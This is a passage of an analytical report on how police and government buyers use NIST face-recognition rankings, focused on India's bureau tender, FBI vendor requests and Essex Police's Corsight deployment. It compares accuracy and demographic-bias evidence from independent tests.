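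A. Mohan Krishna, the bureau's deputy director, replied that the NIST requirement was meant to ensure that systems could work together. That is a good reason to require a common format for photographs, and the tender did refer to a "NIST format". But FRVT measures accuracy, not whether one company's system works with another's, so compatibility is a poor reason to prefer companies that have taken part in it.

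The bureau cancelled the tender and issued a new version on 22 June 2020, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *IFF's Legal Notice to the NCRB on the Revised RFP*. The foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wanted the bureau to withdraw the new version too, citing privacy and free expression. Biometric Update's *Requirements for India’s national law enforcement face biometrics system updated to help* (2020) reports that the bureau halved the turnover requirement and exempted officially recognised start-ups from it. These changes met some of the domestic companies' complaints. International bidders still needed to have been in FRVT at least once since 2016, but any result satisfied this condition, even a bad one, so the bureau learned little about those bidders from it.

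Awarding points for rank would separate good results from bad, but it would also exaggerate small differences. In 2021, SenseTime and 12th-placed N-Tech Lab differed by two misses per 10,000 searches, but a buyer who gave points for each place could score them far apart. The scores would also depend on which category and date the buyer chose. Awarding points for the error rate itself would avoid exaggerating small differences, but the scores would still depend on the category and date.

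### The FBI's requests to vendors

The FBI has used NIST's tests more loosely, in requests for information about its national biometric database, Next Generation Identification. An agency sends such a request to learn what companies can offer before it decides what to buy. In one, the FBI accepted that vendors package their algorithms differently for each customer, but wrote that the matching algorithms should be "just as proficient and accurate" as those submitted to NIST. Biometric Update's *FBI looking at biometric matching algorithms for NGI issues RFI* quotes the passage.

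In a 2026 request, the FBI asked vendors for false match and false non-match rates, along with average, median and worst-case response times. It suggested NIST evaluations or comparable independent tests as supporting evidence, according to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization*. Asking for both kinds of error is an improvement on Virginia's 1:N rule, which considered only misses, and accepting other tests allows a company that has never entered NIST's to provide evidence. Whichever test a vendor cites, the delivered software may be less accurate than the version tested. A buyer can only find out by testing the delivered software itself, as India's bureau planned to do.

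## Does a high rank show that a system will work where it is used?

A high rank shows that an algorithm outperformed its rivals on NIST's photographs. A police force uses its own photographs, gallery, cameras and match threshold, and its own officers check the matches. Each of these can change how often the system finds the right person or picks out the wrong one.

The setting can matter even when the software stays the same. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes a test of one algorithm, at one threshold, on video from five days of police deployments. The algorithm recognised participants on 84% of their walks past the cameras at Oxford Street and 93% at Piccadilly Circus three weeks later, on 28 July 2022. The mix of participants also changed between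 the two days, so the setting may not explain the whole gap.

Photographs also differ in quality. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods on good images, but that nobody has comprehensively measured its accuracy by race and gender on poor images.

Defenders of the rankings can reply that a common test on photographs vendors haven't seen still separates strong algorithms from weak ones. No police force could test hundreds of products in the street. An algorithm that fails to match 28% of pairs of photographs of the same person, as Rank One's did in 2017, is unlikely to do better with images from a camera on a police van.

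Both arguments are right, so a buyer can use NIST's tables to draw up a shortlist and then test the chosen product where it will be used. Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, calls street trials "an important opportunity to collect information" in the university's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*, although she found that earlier British trials had neglected the technology's social effects. Essex Police, a force east of London, used its system on the streets before commissioning independent tests.

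### Essex Police and the figure of 0.0006

Essex Police began using live face recognition regularly in August 2024. Cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of about 2,000 people, and officers check each alert before they approach anyone. A contractor called Digital Barriers provides the software, which is made by Corsight, an Israeli company that also had an algorithm on Virginia's approved list. British public bodies must by law consider whether their policies might discriminate, so the force asked for independent evidence on bias. Corsight supplied NIST results from mid-2022.

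Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, sets out those results. Stephen Jennings is the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments. His assessment gives false match rates (FMR) for an algorithm called Corsight_003, at a threshold that fixes the rate for white men at 1 in 1,000:

| Group | FMR |
|---|---|
| White men | 0.0010 |
| Black men | 0.0007 |
| White women | 0.0005 |
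| Black women | 0.0011 |

The "bias differential" is the highest rate minus the lowest:

0.0011 − 0.0005 = 0.0006

According to the assessment, this was the lowest differential of any algorithm submitted at the time. But dividing the same two rates gives 2.2, so the software was more than twice as likely to falsely match two Black women as two white women. Subtracting the rates doesn't show this ratio, and the difference shrinks whenever all the rates shrink. If a stricter threshold made every rate 1,000 times lower, the differential would fall to 0.0000006, but the false match rate for Black women would still be 2.2 times the rate for white women.

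NIST's own table of demographic effects ranks algorithms by the ratio of false matches between the groups with the most and the fewest. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* found that Corsight's algorithm ranked 22nd with a ratio of 113, while IDEMIA's ranked first with a ratio of 5. The magazine found nothing on NIST's website to support either the 0.0006 figure or the claim to have the least biased algorithm.

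The ratios of 2.2 and 113 can both come from genuine NIST data, because a table with only four broad groups averages out extremes that appear in NIST's finer breakdown by age, sex and region of birth. Corsight's false match rate, for example, was about 100 times higher for West African women than for Eastern European men.

Corsight told Computer Weekly that the magazine's facts were "partial, manipulated and misleading" and that NIST and others had proved Corsight's algorithms to be the least biased in the industry. When the magazine asked which facts were wrong, the company didn't specify any.

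The force also relied on a September 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which Corsight's algorithm identified 99.8% of enrolled people. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, objected that this test compared groups only on how often people were correctly identified. False identifications pose a greater risk to innocent passers-by. Corsight had also advertised that it ranked "#1" in the test overall and for dark skin, Asian and female faces. The department responded in August 2023, "We do not know what this claim, being '#1' is referring to", and added that companies were supposed to clear such claims with it first.

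### A threshold that nobody would use in the street

Corsight's figures came from NIST's 1:1 test, but checking a camera image against a watchlist is a 1:N search. Patrick Grother told Computer Weekly that false positives in a search should rise in line with the 1:1 rate if the developer builds the search from separate 1:1 comparisons, but that "some developers do not implement 1:N search that way".

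If Corsight's search works this way, an FMR of about 0.001 and a watchlist of 2,000 would produce about two false matches for every face scanned. Essex Police had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments by February 2026, which would have produced more than five million false matches, but the force recorded four. Essex therefore uses a far stricter threshold than the one that produced the 0.0006 figure, and the NIST figures don't show how evenly the software treats different groups at that stricter threshold.

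In an earlier version of its assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above". That figure came from a test of NEC's software, which Essex doesn't use, and different algorithms score on different scales. In July 2024 the force tried Corsight's system on its own officers, recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45, and chose 55 to be safer. In January 2025, five months after deployments began, it confirmed in response to a freedom of information request that it had not carried out or commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing.

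### Two tests, 39 points apart

Two independent tests followed, both published in March 2026. One was *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge, and the other was an evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 people, from acting agencies and the police cadets |
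| Setting | Live cameras on police vans in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Stored video from London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Correct identifications at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89% |

Both results are well below the 99.8% from the American test. The Cambridge study is closer to an operational test because it used the force's vans in an Essex street. The laboratory ran the software offline and calls its work a technology evaluation, although the video came from real deployments.

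Several features of the laboratory's test probably made recognition easier. Its staff photographed participants facing forward, in even light and without glasses, on the same day they walked past the cameras. All five test days were bright and sunny. Participants could walk normally and talk, but they could not look down at their phones as they approached. The laboratory's watchlist of about 180,000 images was far longer than any Essex uses, which should have made its test harder, so watchlist size doesn't explain the gap.

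A small exercise by the force gives some support to the Cambridge figure. After a deployment in Southend in October 2024, staff replayed the footage with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The live system had made four correct alerts and one false alert. The replay produced four more alerts that also looked correct, though Jennings calls the comparison inconclusive. If they were correct, the live system had found only four of at least eight listed people in the footage.

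The software may also have differed. The laboratory tested a version called Apollo 4, while NIST had tested Corsight_003 three years earlier. Essex Police says both British studies tested the algorithm it currently uses, but it also reports that Corsight changed the algorithm after the Cambridge results. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises Essex's public services, suggested that the force bring the two teams together to find out why their results differed. Essex Police's later account, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), reports the committee's advice not to favour one study but does not explain why the results differed.

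False alerts were rare in both tests. The laboratory recorded seven at threshold 55, all involving just three people, which is a false positive rate (FPIR) of 0.17% on the list of 180,000. It then scaled the result to shorter lists by assuming that the rate falls in proportion to their length:

0.17% × 18,000 / 180,000 = 0.017%, or about 1 in 5,700

For 1,800 images, the same method gives a rate of about 1 in 57,000. At that rate Essex would have had about 45 false alerts in its first 76 deployments, but it had four. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the force counts faces, which may include the same person more than once, while the laboratory counted walks past the cameras.

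### Differences between ethnic groups

Both studies found that the software was best at recognising Black men. In the Cambridge test, it identified about ten more Black participants than white ones for every 100 of each who passed, a statistically significant difference. The laboratory's figures were 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but it judged that a difference of this size could have arisen by chance. Only 51 Black men and 86 white men took part, so this result doesn't show that the software recognises both groups equally well. Chance is also a less convincing explanation because the Cambridge test found the same pattern with different people.

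In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. The force replied that its past deployments showed no disparity in alerts, stops or arrests. But it doesn't normally record the ethnicity of the people on its watchlists, so it can't tell whether it found a larger share of the Black people on those lists than of the white people.

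The laboratory found a larger difference in false alerts, and it grew as the threshold fell. These are the rates on the list of 180,000:

| Group | Threshold 55 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.83% | 2.67% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 0.20% | 0.59% | 3.14% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.24% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0.35% |

At a threshold of 55, there were only seven false alerts, too few to establish a difference, but the differences at 50 and 40 were statistically significant. The laboratory calls a system equitable if it shows no significant differences, or only ones too small to matter in use. At a threshold of 50, it expected the false alert rate for Black women to exceed 1 in 1,000 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, which it called inequitable, but not with a watchlist of 1,800.

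The Cambridge researchers also noted that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. They thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If ethnicity made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that four or more of the six were Black. The force's assessment nevertheless summarises the Cambridge result as showing no disparity in incorrect identification.

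Corsight's false matches in London and Cardiff were most common among Black women. The same problem had appeared in NIST's demographic table, where they were most common among older West African women. A buyer who had read the table instead of the vendor's figure would have known which group to check first.

### The pause and the return

The force stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings says it did so because of three false alerts in nine days and the need to respond to the Cambridge findings. A spokesperson mentioned only the possible bias, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

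One of the three false alerts shows how a system that did well in testing can fail on a different kind of watchlist photograph. The system matched a side view of a missing child to the wrong person with a score of 75.46. The laboratory had used front-facing photographs and seen no false alert above 61. Essex Police attributes all its false alerts to poor-quality images, but this file was more than twice the recommended size. The force now rejects any watchlist photograph in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, though this wouldn't necessarily exclude a sharp side view.

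The Cambridge researchers thought the force could safely lower its threshold. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, said that lowering it from 55 to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, which was "not necessarily" worth it. The false alarm figure seems to come from the list of 180,000. On a list of 2,000, it would mean one extra false alert per 39,000 faces, or about one per deployment. Essex averages fewer than five correct alerts per deployment, so if the laboratory's rates hold there, the gain would be roughly one more identification every eleven deployments, and Taylor was right to doubt the change.

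The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed in April 2026. By about the end of July it had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and made 57 arrests without a false match, according to a Corsight announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Of the 173 alerts, 30 led to no intervention, and it isn't clear how the force confirmed that those 30 were correct. The force's website also lists one incorrect intervention on a day with no incorrect alerts, which may be a clerical error.

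These results are well within the limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces that Essex Police (2026) adopted in its procedure. They don't show how many listed people walked past unnoticed, the point on which the two studies disagreed most. Arrests don't show whether the system reduces crime either, and Big Brother Watch points out that the Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. The vans were still in use in Basildon and Southend in late October, according to Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026).

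### Forces that tested NEC's software

The Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police use software from NEC, which ranked first in NIST's 1:N results in 2021. South Wales Police had lost a case in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, partly because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its system might discriminate. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's software for the two forces, using video from their own deployments, and found that false positives were equitable across groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above. The forces couldn't have worked out that threshold from NEC's NIST rank.

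The Metropolitan Police have since reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in a pilot in Croydon, south London. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force hadn't released the full evaluation. The result fits NEC's high NIST ranking, but Corsight, which had no comparable ranking, has reported similarly few false alerts in Essex. A low number of false alerts may be due as much to a strict threshold as to a good algorithm.

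The laboratory later used the same video and method to test Corsight's algorithm, as Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* confirms. British police forces therefore have results for two products from the same test on British streets, which are more useful to them than either vendor's NIST ranking.

In December 2025 the Home Office identified bias in the algorithm that police use to search photographs in the Police National Database, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It chose IDEMIA to replace Cognitec as supplier. IDEMIA's ratio of 5 in NIST's demographic table is a good reason to shortlist it, but that ratio comes from 1:1 comparisons. Police will search a large gallery of custody photographs, often with poor images from security cameras. The Home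 Office needs results for the delivered version at the threshold police will use.
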